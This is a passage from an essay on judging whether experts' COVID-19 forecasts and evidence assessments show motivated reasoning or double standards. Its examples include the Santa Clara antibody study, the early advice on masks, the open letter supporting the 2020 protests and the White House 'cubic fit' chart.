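A well-calibrated person would have captured three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts captured 1.8 and the public 0.5. The typical expert was too optimistic about deaths, infections and the fatality rate in Britain, but too pessimistic about the worldwide fatality rate by a factor of two. Members of the public underestimated infections about 25-fold and overestimated the British fatality rate more than threefold, so it is hard to call them optimists or pessimists.

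These hit rates are approximate. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and asked them for a best guess before a range, which tends to make the range too narrow. Only the number of deaths comes from an official count, while the other three outcomes rest on estimates that Imperial College published in October 2020. The survey does show that experts typically underestimated British deaths by a wide margin, although as a group they had no obvious motive to do so.

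American modellers made the same kind of mistake. McAndrew and Reich ran 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020 and averaged the experts' probabilities into a pooled forecast. There were 41 experts, and each took part at least once. In the first four surveys, the pooled median forecast of reported cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In five surveys, the experts forecast American deaths by the end of the year. The pooled central estimates ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the reported total was 336,802.

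The pool was much better at stating its uncertainty than at predicting the case count. Its 90% ranges contained the weekly count all 13 times. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would manage that about a quarter of the time (0.9 to the power of 13), so the ranges need not have been too wide. Individual modellers did worse. Recchia and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 participants in a mid-March survey gave a largest figure that was below the actual case count for 29 March. Averaging forecasts from people who are each overconfident, but who disagree with one another, can produce a forecast with suitable uncertainty. Comparing an accused individual with such a pool is unfair, because most of the pool's own members would fail the same comparison.

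Whether experts predict too many or too few cases also depends on whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from 90 people in Britain between May and August 2021, 21 of whom described themselves as experts. The group's 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the actual number 69% of the time. The group predicted too few cases while numbers were rising, and far too many in the three weeks after the July peak. The official combined forecast, which came mainly from computer models, made the same two errors. People with no preference about the answer would also make these errors if they expected the current trend to continue.

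Overconfidence lasted well beyond the first months. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams and reports that 95% ranges contained fewer than half the outcomes while the three largest waves it examined were growing. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

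A shared habit of thought can make experts err in the same direction as consistently as motivated reasoning would, even when they have no common stake in the outcome. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), Munday, Rosello and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists towards the end of an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Twelve of them overestimated how many districts would have at least two cases and underestimated how many would have at least 20. Munday and colleagues suggest that the specialists were over-cautious about the virus reaching new places but confident that responders would quickly contain it there.

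### What a shared error is worth

Suppose that 95% of experts who wanted a mild epidemic would have underestimated the number of deaths, and that 80% of experts with no such wish would have too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An assessor who initially saw a 20% chance that an expert was biased should raise it only to 23% after seeing the expert underestimate deaths, however large the mistake was.

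A run of errors can be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a single error. If a forecaster is as likely to miss high as low, the chance that six independent misses all fall on the favoured side is 1 in 64. But the surveys suggest that errors are often not symmetric. Suppose 80% of unbiased experts' misses fall on that side, and 95% of motivated experts' misses do. The chance of six such misses in a row is then 26% for an unbiased expert and 74% for a motivated one. That likelihood ratio of 2.8 would raise a 20% probability of motivated reasoning to 41%.

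Independence matters even more. A forecaster who thinks that the virus is no deadlier than flu might publish low figures for national deaths, hospital beds, intensive care, deaths in one city, deaths in another and the length of the epidemic. Those are six forecasts but only one mistake. Statisticians have a formula for the intermediate cases. When estimating an average error, n errors with a correlation of ρ between them are worth about

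n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and six that all come from the same assumption are worth one. An assessor should therefore look for forecasts about different subjects, or forecasts made after the person had replaced the faulty assumption.

How the assessor found the record also matters. If 64 unbiased forecasters each made six independent forecasts, on average one would miss on the favoured side all six times. Critics would notice that person and might never hear of the other 63. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because a forecast that failed badly is easier to remember than one that was roughly right. It is safest to collect every dated forecast the person made in a given period before checking any of them.

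### John Ioannidis and the Santa Clara study

The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis became famous for a 2005 paper arguing that most published research findings are false. On 17 March 2020 the health news site STAT published his essay *A fiasco in the making*, which warned that governments were making decisions about the pandemic without reliable data. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* (2020), an opinion article in his defence, reports that he thought American deaths could be as low as 10,000, the figure his critics seized on, or could approach the level of the 1918 flu pandemic.

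Read as a forecast, the range was so wide that it could hardly miss, and the 336,802 deaths by the end of the year fell inside it. The low figure of 10,000 deaths can also be read as a scenario, one that required the epidemic to stay small. Bhattacharya says in *Dr. Jay Bhattacharya Reveals Stanford University's Attempts To Derail COVID Studies* that his colleague's essay put the plausible fatality rate between 0.05% and 1%. At those rates, 10,000 deaths would mean between 1 million and 20 million people infected, or 0.3% to 6% of Americans.

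Disinterested experts had not ruled out a toll as low as 10,000 deaths. On 16 March, the day before the essay appeared, McAndrew and Reich's pooled 90% range started at 6,000 deaths, and the pooled probability of more than 100,000 was 66%. So it was reasonable to mention 10,000 as a possibility, but anyone who took it as the likely figure was far more optimistic than most modellers. The essay did lean towards one side of the policy argument. Its closing lines, which MedicalBrief reprinted, include a warning that with long lockdowns "billions, not just millions, of lives may be eventually at stake".

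The antibody study that followed is easier to assess. On 3 and 4 April 2020, a team including Ioannidis, Jay Bhattacharya and Eran Bendavid tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements. Fifty of them (1.5%) tested positive. Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* describes the first preprint's calculation. Reweighting the sample to match the county by postcode, race and sex raised the figure to 2.8%, and correcting for test errors gave between 2.5% and 4.2%. That implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections in a county with 956 confirmed cases. Assuming 100 deaths, the fatality rate was 0.12% to 0.2%.

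When so few people test positive, the result depends heavily on the test's false-positive rate, the share of uninfected people who test positive anyway. The standard correction is

share infected = (share testing positive − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

where sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test detects. The table applies it to the 50 positives before any reweighting, using the sensitivity of 82.8% that the team later published. The last column assumes 100 deaths and a county of 1.9 million people.

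| False-positive rate | Expected false positives | Share infected | Infection fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 1.0% | 33 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1.5% | 50 | 0% | No estimate possible |

A false-positive rate of 1.5% would have produced all 50 positives even if no one had been infected. The Stanford Daily noted that this rate was within the margin of error of the trials the team had relied on. The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman told the newspaper that the true share was obviously not zero, but that "the data are consistent with zero". Other samples from the area also pointed to fewer infections. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reported antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) in early April. Neither group was a random sample of the public.

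The Stanford team posted a revision within two weeks. The final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), uses 18 assessments of the test to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It puts the share infected at 1.2% before reweighting (95% range 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after (1.3% to 4.2%). *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) compares the unweighted figures with a reanalysis by Gelman and Bob Carpenter, whose range was 0.3% to 2.1%. The team dropped its highest estimate and admitted more uncertainty, but kept its main conclusion that infections were far more numerous than confirmed cases.

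That conclusion was sound. Even the unweighted estimate implies 23,000 infections, about 19 for every confirmed case. In March and April, McAndrew and Reich's experts thought that testing had found between 6% and 16% of American infections, and most later studies suggest that testing had missed far more than they thought. But 23,000 infections and 100 deaths give a fatality rate of 0.43%, more than double the top of the range that had made headlines.

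The study's flaws biased its estimate of the fatality rate in both directions. Neglecting false positives lowered the estimate, as would an excess of volunteers who signed up because they had been ill. Bhattacharya says that unauthorised recruiting brought in too many people from the county's richer north, where he thinks infection was rarer. That would have raised the estimate. Taia Wang, a Stanford specialist who checked the test, refused to put her name on the paper partly because the test performed poorly on samples with few antibodies, according to emails that BuzzFeed News obtained. A test that misses mild infections also makes the fatality rate look too high. Her colleague Scott Boyd worried about false positives. Bendavid did too, although he thought that the existing data showed "good specificity", meaning a low false-positive rate.

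Some of the team's statements about the results are harder to defend. BuzzFeed News quotes Ioannidis as telling *Wired* on 1 May 2020 that the virus's fatality was "more or less the same as influenza, about 0.1 percent". He was describing the virus in general and gave no range or conditions. By the end of that year, recorded deaths in the United States had reached 0.1% of the population of about 332 million, so the claim could be right there only if every American had caught the virus by then.

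Ioannidis later reported a higher figure, a median of 0.27% across 51 locations. Recchia and colleagues derived a worldwide estimate of 0.46% from Imperial College's work. Ioannidis's peers had erred in the other direction on this question. In April the median British expert estimated 1% for the world, and half of the experts gave figures between 0.5% and 1.5%. Ioannidis's 0.1% was well outside that range, so it is much better evidence that something particular to him influenced his judgement than an underestimate of total deaths would be. The influence could have been a wish, an earlier public position, or too much confidence in his own study.

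### The airline founder's donation

BuzzFeed News reported in May 2020 that David Neeleman, the founder of the airline JetBlue and an opponent of continued lockdowns, had given $5,000 towards the study. The preprint had not disclosed the donation. The report drew on a complaint to Stanford by an anonymous whistleblower involved in the research, who wrote that concern about "a severe conflict of interest is unavoidable".

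The people involved disagreed about who had known of the donation. Ioannidis said he was "not personally aware" of it and that the money came from an anonymised pool of gifts to the university. Neeleman said the study's authors did know, but denied influencing their methods or results. Bendavid said the study had many funders and none had influenced it. According to the Scientific American article, a law firm that investigated for Stanford found no evidence that funders had affected the study's "design, execution, or reporting". Stanford did not release the findings. The magazine later added that the article's writers had previously collaborated with Ioannidis, and apologised for several errors and omissions.

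The donation is a weak explanation for what the scientists believed. Neeleman had far more money at stake than they did, and they had little to gain personally from $5,000 for a university study. The dates also count against it. Ioannidis published his essay on 17 March, and Bhattacharya and Bendavid made a similar argument in the *Wall Street Journal* on 24 March, both before the study took place. The published emails don't show that the donation came before those articles. Bhattacharya traces his own view to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when antibody-based fatality estimates of around 0.01% replaced early ones above 5%. If so, he had a prior much like adviser A's, though he gave this account years later.

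The articles are a more plausible source of bias. By the time the blood samples came in, all three scientists had publicly suggested that the fatality rate might be far lower than people feared, and a high infection count would support that view. But they had also called for this kind of study, which was risky if they wanted to protect their opinion. Bhattacharya suspects that a financial interest in antibody tests partly explains why Stanford administrators interfered with the study. He offers this as a belief, and it needs the same checks as the accusation against his team.

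### Forecasts that were too grim

In June 2020, Ioannidis and two colleagues made the opposite complaint, that forecasters had greatly exaggerated the danger. They cited New York, where officials had heard that they might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April, as the pressure on intensive care began to ease, 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus. A Massachusetts General Hospital model had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but there were 896. They listed groupthink and models "tuned to get desirable results" among the possible causes of such errors.

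The Georgia forecast was about 26 times too high, a larger proportional miss than the typical British expert's underestimate of deaths. The same questions apply to it. Did Georgia reopen as the model assumed? How wide was the stated range? Did other forecasters with the same information expect anything similar? McAndrew and Reich's experts, asked at about the same time, expected cases in Georgia to roughly double if it loosened restrictions, so the hospital's forecast looks unusual. That may be because of a bad assumption, and nothing in the list of failures shows that the modellers wanted a high number.

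The list also cannot show that forecasters in general exaggerated, because it consists of prominent failures and its table of predictions about hospital beds contains only overestimates. Ioannidis and colleagues object to another paper's analysis of 72 famous epidemics because people remember the worst ones, and a similar objection applies to their own choice of examples. Recchia and colleagues did not choose their experts for having been wrong, and those experts mostly underestimated deaths. However, the experts overestimated the worldwide fatality rate, which supports the complaint that early fatality estimates were inflated.

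One entry in the list compares two predictions from the same model, rather than a prediction with the outcome. In early April 2020, the model predicted that Tennessee would need about 15,500 hospital beds. Ioannidis and colleagues compare this with the model's prediction of 1,232 beds a few days later, after its makers had updated it. The original prediction may well have been far too high, but a revision by a factor of 12 doesn't show that the forecast failed.

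### Explaining a miss

The experts the public hears from most may be unusually prone to overconfidence. Recchia and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' forecasts of world politics. Experts who advised governments and gave interviews more often were also more overconfident. Tetlock thought the media might seek out confident experts because they are more quotable, and that confident experts might also seek more attention. A bold public forecast that fails is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster wanted a particular outcome, because the media may have chosen the forecaster for being bold.

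A forecaster's response to a failed forecast can be more informative. Forecasters explain nearly every failure, and most of their explanations are sometimes true. Those who overestimated deaths can say that people heeded the warning, and those who underestimated them can say that the epidemic was nearly over when a new wave began, or that the early data were poor. An assessor can check what each explanation implies. If people heeded the warning, contacts between them should have fallen before infections did. If the data were poor, the forecaster knew or should have known it at the time and should have given a wide range.

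An explanation is less convincing if the forecaster uses it only for misses. A modeller who excuses an overestimate as a worst case should not claim success when a different worst case comes true. Likewise, an optimist who blames an underestimate on bad data should not claim success when equally bad data support a low figure.

A good correction quotes the original claim, gives the size and direction of the error, and identifies the assumption that failed. It also revises other claims that relied on that assumption. Someone who concludes that a test produced more false positives than expected should revise the infection count, then the fatality rate, and then any comparison with flu. The next forecast should change too. McAndrew and Reich began sending their experts weekly feedback on 9 March 2020, and from the fifth survey onwards the pool's average error in forecasting cases was only 2.5%.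 The early underestimates did not persist, though having more data probably helped too.

The Santa Clara team did part of this. It published wider ranges, used more evidence about the test and reported the estimate before and after reweighting. But in his later account of the study, Bhattacharya says the virus had spread to "at least 2.8% of the population". In the published paper, 2.8% is the central estimate, and the range starts at 1.3%.

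## Checking the stated reasons for a double standard

Most people who make a public judgement about an epidemic also give reasons for it, and an assessor can check those reasons long before anyone can score the forecast. The assessor looks for a double standard, which means holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter test than welcome evidence of the same quality.

The assessor first lists each reason the person gave for accepting or rejecting a piece of evidence, with its date. Each reason must be specific enough to check against other evidence, such as "the volunteers came from Facebook" rather than "the study was flawed". Someone who rejected the Santa Clara antibody study for that reason should also have hesitated over the low infection rate among local blood donors, who were not a random sample either. If they cited the donor figure without hesitation, the assessor needs to explain why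 they treated the two samples differently.

| What to look for | Example | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting weaker evidence for the welcome conclusion | Rejecting an alarming preprint because nobody has reviewed it, then citing a reassuring one | The reassuring preprint had better data. |
| Changing the measure | Citing case numbers until they rise, then citing deaths | Testing expanded, so case numbers were no longer comparable. |
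| Changing the comparison group | Comparing one's country with its neighbours, then with the worst-hit country | The neighbours changed how they counted deaths. |
| Stopping the search early | Asking for a second opinion only after bad news | The bad news was less certain, or a mistake about it would cost more. |

Changing the measure can mislead people even when every statement is true. Because deaths lag behind infections, someone who switches from cases to deaths at the start of a wave can truthfully report good news for a while longer. People can also change the standard they compare against. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of people who compare a politician they dislike with how politicians should behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave.

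### The reversal check

In the reversal check, an assessor considers whether the person would have accepted the same study if it had produced the opposite result. The assessor can't observe this directly, but can look for two studies with similar methods and opposite results and compare what the person said about each. Comments the person made about a study's design before its results came out are even better evidence, because the results cannot have influenced them.

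The check works best on features of a study that don't depend on its result. Celniker (2022) argues in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* that it is hard to think of an unbiased reason for calling a given sample size less adequate when the findings are unwelcome. An expert may still doubt a surprising result, as adviser A could, but the result doesn't change the size of the sample.

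An assessor who finds a double standard in an opponent's reasoning should also ask whether the same reasoning would have looked like ordinary caution in an ally. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a psychology website how biased they thought the average Democrat and the average Republican were. Democrats rated the average Republican as substantially more biased, and Republicans believed the reverse.

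### Asking for a second test

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. In one experiment, participants turned over cards with unflattering information about a student until they felt able to judge his intelligence. According to an account that Decision Science News quotes, participants who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say.

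Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* also describes an experiment with a supposed test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited. Some were told that a colour change would mean they were ill, and others that it would mean they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have upset the test, and rated it as less accurate.

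An unbiased person might also have repeated the test after a bad result, even though this looks like a double standard. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency and that the test is wrong 10% of the time. After a good result, the chance of being healthy is over 99%, so a second test would add little. After a bad result, the chance of being ill is only 32%, so a second test would be very useful. Healthy students had good reason to be surprised by a bad result, and the experiment cannot fully separate their surprise from their disappointment.

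How people treat the first result matters more than whether they ask for a second. Someone can test as often as they like if they combine all the results, but if they keep testing until a good result appears and ignore the bad ones, they will often be falsely reassured. With this test, a person who has the deficiency has a 10% chance of a reassuring result on the first try, but a 27% chance of at least one such result in three tries. A minister who commissions new models until one is reassuring runs the same risk, even if every modeller is honest.

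### Physicians and an unnamed drug

We might expect medical training to protect people from such double standards, at least about medicine. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues recruited 592 American critical care physicians and 900 laypeople for *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (2023). After exclusions, they analysed 410 responses from physicians and 882 from laypeople. They surveyed the physicians in three rounds between April 2020 and April 2022, and the laypeople during the last round. The physicians read about a severely ill COVID-19 patient, chose treatments, and rated each treatment's effectiveness and the quality of the evidence for it. All participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

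Ideology predicted eight of the ten outcomes examined among physicians and all six among laypeople, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, local politics and other differences. Each step towards the conservative end of the scale shifted physicians' answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations and laypeople's by 0.20. Physicians were less divided mainly because liberal and moderate physicians agreed with each other. The gap between conservatives and moderates was often about as large among physicians as among laypeople.

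The clearest example was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Donald Trump had promoted. Conservative physicians were about five times as likely as their colleagues to say they would give it to the patient. Levin and colleagues do not report percentages, but their effect size implies something like 10% against 2%. If so, the great majority of conservative physicians would not have used the drug either.

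These differences don't show that anyone applied a double standard, because liberals and conservatives may have seen different information. A preference for Fox News, the conservative cable channel, predicted eight of the outcomes, and adjusting for people's choice of channel reduced the link with ideology by an average of 28%. Levin and colleagues caution that this figure combines the effect of watching a channel with the effect of the traits that lead people to watch it. They found no link between physicians' ideology and how the physicians kept up with research.

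The researchers tested directly for a double standard by hiding a drug's name from some participants. All participants read about a large randomised trial that had found no evidence that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, worked against COVID-19. Physicians read a shortened scientific abstract, and laypeople read a summary in the style of a news article. The researchers chose at random who would see the name "ivermectin" and who would see "GL-22". Participants then rated how informative and rigorous the study was, and how likely its authors were to be biased.

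More conservative participants criticised the trial more on all three counts when the text named ivermectin, and this link with ideology was stronger than when the drug was called "GL-22". In the two samples combined, a result this strong would rarely arise by chance. The effect appeared smaller among physicians, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the results for physicians alone were inconclusive. Ideology clearly predicted what physicians thought of several treatments, but it remains uncertain whether it changed how they judged the ivermectin trial.

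It is also uncertain which side had the double standard. The gap between liberals and conservatives may have widened when the drug was named because conservatives became harsher, or because liberals became more generous towards a trial that suited them. Hiding a drug's name also has the weakness that Tappin and colleagues saw in Kahan's experiment, because an unwelcome result may be a surprising one. A conservative who had heard many reports of ivermectin working would have had some reason to be surprised by the trial.

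### Measuring wishes and expectations separately

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, tried to separate these two influences in four experiments with 4,010 participants. In the first three, participants first stated what they wanted (for instance, whether they supported capital punishment) and what they expected (such as whether capital punishment reduces crime). They then read about a study, such as one reporting that capital punishment lowered murder rates, or one reporting that trigger warnings did not make people less anxious before they saw distressing material. Some participants, chosen at random, rated the study's methods before learning the result, and the others rated them afterwards.

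The ratings people gave before they knew the result served as an impartial benchmark, since nobody can favour a result they have not seen. The ratings of people who knew the result depended more on their existing views. Wishes and expectations each affected the ratings when the researchers controlled for the other. The effect of expectations could come from honest surprise, although Celniker counts it as a bias when the question is only about the quality of the methods. The effect of wishes is better evidence of motivated reasoning, because it appeared among people who expected the same result.

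As Hutmacher and colleagues point out, wishes and expectations can also produce each other, so asking two questions may not be enough to separate them. Random assignment makes the comparison between the early and late ratings fair, but it cannot guarantee that a questionnaire has captured everything a person expected. If it missed something, the researchers could have mistaken part of an expectation for a wish.

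The bias showed much more in harsh ratings of unwelcome studies than in generous ratings of welcome ones. Criticisms of an unwelcome study are therefore the most likely to contain a double standard. An assessor can start with those criticisms and check whether the same faults went unmentioned in a welcome study.

### When a costly mistake justifies a higher bar

People sometimes have a good reason to ask for more evidence on one side. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. A drug company should need much stronger evidence that its drug has no lethal side effects than a belt maker needs that its buckles will not break. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. Lichtenstein (2022), in *Inconvenient Truth and Inductive Risk in Covid-19 Science*, expresses the idea as a threshold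 for accepting a claim:

threshold = 1 / (1 + cost of wrongly rejecting it / cost of wrongly accepting it).

The ski-resort official used the same rule to close the resort at a 10% risk of an outbreak. It explains why a regulator might demand strong evidence before recommending hydroxychloroquine, which could harm patients or divert them from better treatments. It also explains why the same regulator might approve a vaccine on less evidence than usual during an emergency, when delay could lead to many deaths.

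Inductive risk excuses different standards only if the person considers both possible mistakes about each treatment. Lichtenstein describes partisans who ask only what will happen if the other side's treatment turns out to be useless, and only what will happen if people wrongly reject their own side's treatment. Both questions are reasonable, but someone who picks which one to ask about each drug can justify any preference.

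The consequences of a mistake are also a better excuse for a double standard in decisions, such as when to close a resort, than in beliefs about the risk. They cannot make a trial's methods worse, so they would not excuse the participants who rated a study lower after learning its result.

Lichtenstein adds a further restriction for anyone who speaks with scientific authority, which is that the harm they cite must come from being wrong. Lichtenstein argues that when scientists decide how much evidence a claim needs, they should ignore the harm that accepting an inconvenient claim does even if it is true, and the good that accepting a convenient claim does even if it is false.

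### The early statements on masks

On 17 February 2020, Anthony Fauci, head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told *USA Today* that there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". His stated reason was that air leaks around the masks people buy in a drugstore. On 8 March the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, said in a broadcast interview that masks did not work for the general public in preventing infection. By the summer, officials were telling Americans to wear masks.

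Both men later explained their earlier advice. Fauci said in June that masks had been in very short supply, and that officials feared a rush to buy them would leave health workers without any. Adams said in July that the science had suggested there was little spread from people without symptoms, and that concern about hoarding was "a part of it".

Hoarding is a good example of inconvenience, because a rush for masks would have taken them from hospitals whether or not they protected the public. Suppose that recommending useless masks does 1 unit of harm and dismissing useful ones does 4. An official should then recommend masks if the chance that they work is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If any recommendation also causes hoarding, which does 3 more units of harm, the threshold rises to (1 + 3)/(1 + 4), or 80%.

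| | Masks protect the public | Masks do not protect the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of recommending them | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of dismissing them | 4 | 0 |

During a shortage, wrongly dismissing masks is 1 unit worse than rightly recommending them, while wrongly recommending them is 4 units worse than rightly dismissing them. The threshold for recommending masks rises to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance that masks work would therefore recommend them in normal times and dismiss them during a shortage, without having learned anything new about masks.

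Lichtenstein accepts that officials could try to save masks for hospitals, but not by changing how much evidence they required. Fauci could have asked people not to buy masks because health workers needed them more. Some people might have hoarded masks anyway, though Lichtenstein doubts that this was inevitable. If officials had admitted the real reason while still playing down the value of masks, listeners would have discounted what they said about masks.

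The reversal check here is whether the officials would have required less evidence for masks if masks had been plentiful. Lichtenstein thinks Fauci's later comments make this plausible. But Fauci did not say in those comments that he had thought masks worked. He said there was "not enthusiasm" for everyone to get one, which is compatible with honest doubt about their value.

The officials' defence has some force. Masks could be useless to the public and still valuable to hospitals, because health workers stood close to patients who were coughing out virus. Lichtenstein thinks Fauci probably had this difference in mind. The dates help Fauci more than Adams, because the *Lancet* study of people who were infectious before they had symptoms came out on 24 February, a week after Fauci spoke and two weeks before Adams did. Still, one study did not establish how common spread before symptoms was,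 and Adams had said only that the science did not suggest a high degree of it.

Even if there was a double standard, its cause is unclear. The officials may have believed that masks would not help the public partly because they wanted this to be true, since reserving masks for hospitals would then harm no one else. That would be motivated reasoning with a generous motive. Or they may have thought that masks probably helped and said otherwise, which would be insincere. Lichtenstein thinks the public record contains too little evidence to decide between wishful thinking, lying and manipulation.

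### The open letter on protests

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, setting off large protests across the United States. In early June more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter started by infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington. They wrote that they did "not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission" and supported them as vital to public health. They also said that this support did not extend to all gatherings, and particularly not to protests against stay-at-home orders.

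Critics saw an obvious double standard, since health professionals had spent months warning against crowds. To test the accusation, an assessor has to separate what the signatories believed about infection from how much they valued the protests. If a signatory expected two marches of equal size to cause 100 infections each but supported only the march against racism, the difference would be one of values. A signatory would have a double standard about risk if they expected 20 infections from one march and 100 from the other, even though crowd size, mask use and distancing were the same.

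The letter contains better evidence of a value judgement than of wishful thinking about the risk. It advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, asked officials to prepare for more infections afterwards, and did not claim that the protests were safe. It defended them on the ground that racism was itself a lethal threat to health that predated the virus and worsened its effects. Someone whose wishes had lowered their estimate of the risk would have had less reason to plan for extra cases.

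Some differences in risk were also real. Masks make protesters less likely to infect one another, and many demonstrators against the stay-at-home orders had not worn them. Evidence that the virus spreads less easily outdoors had grown since the first warnings about crowds. A signatory who relied on these facts should have been equally relaxed about a masked, outdoor rally for a cause they disliked.

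The claim that the protests would improve health may still reflect a double standard. It is partly a prediction, because it depends on whether marches lead to changes that save lives, and the letter gave no estimate of how many. An assessor could check whether the people who accepted this claim also accepted an equally loose argument that reopening businesses would save lives by preventing poverty. If they demanded figures from the businesses but not from the protesters, they held the two groups to different standards of evidence, as well as valuing their causes differently.

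Inductive risk cannot settle the dispute, because the good the signatories expected from the protests did not depend on how easily the virus spread in a crowd. That good was a reason to accept the risk, not to think it small. The signatories were entitled as citizens to judge that the protests were worth the risk, but their training gave them special authority only on the number of infections, and a reader of the letter could easily have missed the difference. An assessor also cannot tell from a shared letter what any one signatory privately believed about the risk.

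### The "cubic fit"

On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States. One of its curves, labelled as a cubic fit, fell almost to zero by 15 May. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reported that the curve came from a basic Excel function. Hassett, then a White House adviser, had previously chaired the council.

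A cubic is a formula that contains a time, its square and its cube. The cube eventually outgrows everything else, so the far end of the curve depends almost entirely on whether the number in front of the cube is positive or negative. *Prediction is hard*, a statistician's commentary, explains that when a cubic describes the logarithm of deaths and that number is negative, the curve predicts zero deaths with extreme certainty if run forwards, and millions or billions of deaths in the previous December if run backwards.

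An invented example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Let t be the number of weeks from the middle of the data, and suppose that daily deaths over five weeks happen to fit this cubic exactly:

ln(deaths / 2,000) = 0.3t − 0.05t² − 0.05t³.

The table compares it with a curve of steady growth, which is the best straight line through the logarithms of the same five numbers.

| t, in weeks | Deaths a day in the data | Cubic | Steady growth |
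|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | | 2.7 million | 830 |
| −2 | 1,341 | 1,341 | 1,395 |
| −1 | 1,482 | 1,482 | 1,589 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,810 |
| 1 | 2,443 | 2,443 | 2,061 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,347 |
| 3 | | 813 | 2,673 |
| 4 | | 122 | 3,044 |
| 5 | | 5 | 3,467 |

The steady curve is never more than 18% away from the data, and the cubic fits perfectly. Three weeks later, the steady curve predicts 3,467 deaths a day and the cubic predicts 5. The data give almost no basis for choosing between them, so the forecast comes from the choice of formula. The steady curve is a poor forecast too, because it assumes that nothing will slow the epidemic.

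The economists replied that they had not made a forecast. In a statement reproduced by the blog Balloon Juice (2020), they said the curve was meant to summarise the observed data, and that fitting a curve makes irregular data easier to see. Smoothing was a reasonable aim, since the daily figures rose and fell with the day of the week. But a seven-day average would have smoothed them, and summarising past deaths doesn't require extending the curve beyond the latest data.

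Others in government seem to have read the work as a forecast. According to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Live and Let Die* (2020), many White House aides took an analysis by Hassett's team to predict a peak in mid-April and then a steep fall, and Trump wanted data to justify reopening the economy. The BMJ reported that a White House task force on reopening had used a model by Hassett in which deaths fell almost to zero by 15 May. The aides' reading gave the economists a reason to correct the impression, though it doesn't prove what the economists meant.

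The reversal check is unusually easy to apply to a formula. If the cubic term had had a positive coefficient, the same Excel function would have projected more deaths within weeks than there are people in the United States. It is hard to imagine the economists publishing that curve as a helpful summary. They would have noticed that a cubic was the wrong tool, which they could also have noticed when the curve pointed down.

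The economists also had a less welcome projection available. They noted in their statement that curves from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, had matched the data fairly well. At about the same time, the institute nearly doubled its forecast to 134,475 American deaths by early August, according to Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020). It is unclear whether the economists had seen the new figure when they prepared their chart. If they had, they were using the institute's past accuracy to support a curve that its own forecast contradicted.

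The White House's response to another projection that week doesn't show that the economists applied a double standard, because it came from a spokesman. An internal document from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed deaths rising to about 3,000 a day by 1 June. The spokesman objected that it had not been vetted by other agencies or reached the coronavirus task force, according to a report collected in KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions*. It is fair to ask whether the cubic fit had passed the same tests. The CDC projection also turned out far too high, since about 1,000 Americans a day were dying by the start of June.

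The cubic fit was a bad method with a convenient result, and the economists' defence does not explain why the line extended into the future. Motivated reasoning could explain it, because people have little reason to check a curve they like. Haste or inexperience with epidemics could also explain it. To distinguish between these explanations, an assessor would want to know which other curves the team tried. Motivated reasoning is a much better explanation if they tried several and kept the one that fell fastest than if they used the first option in a menu.

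### Reasons that come too late or look too good

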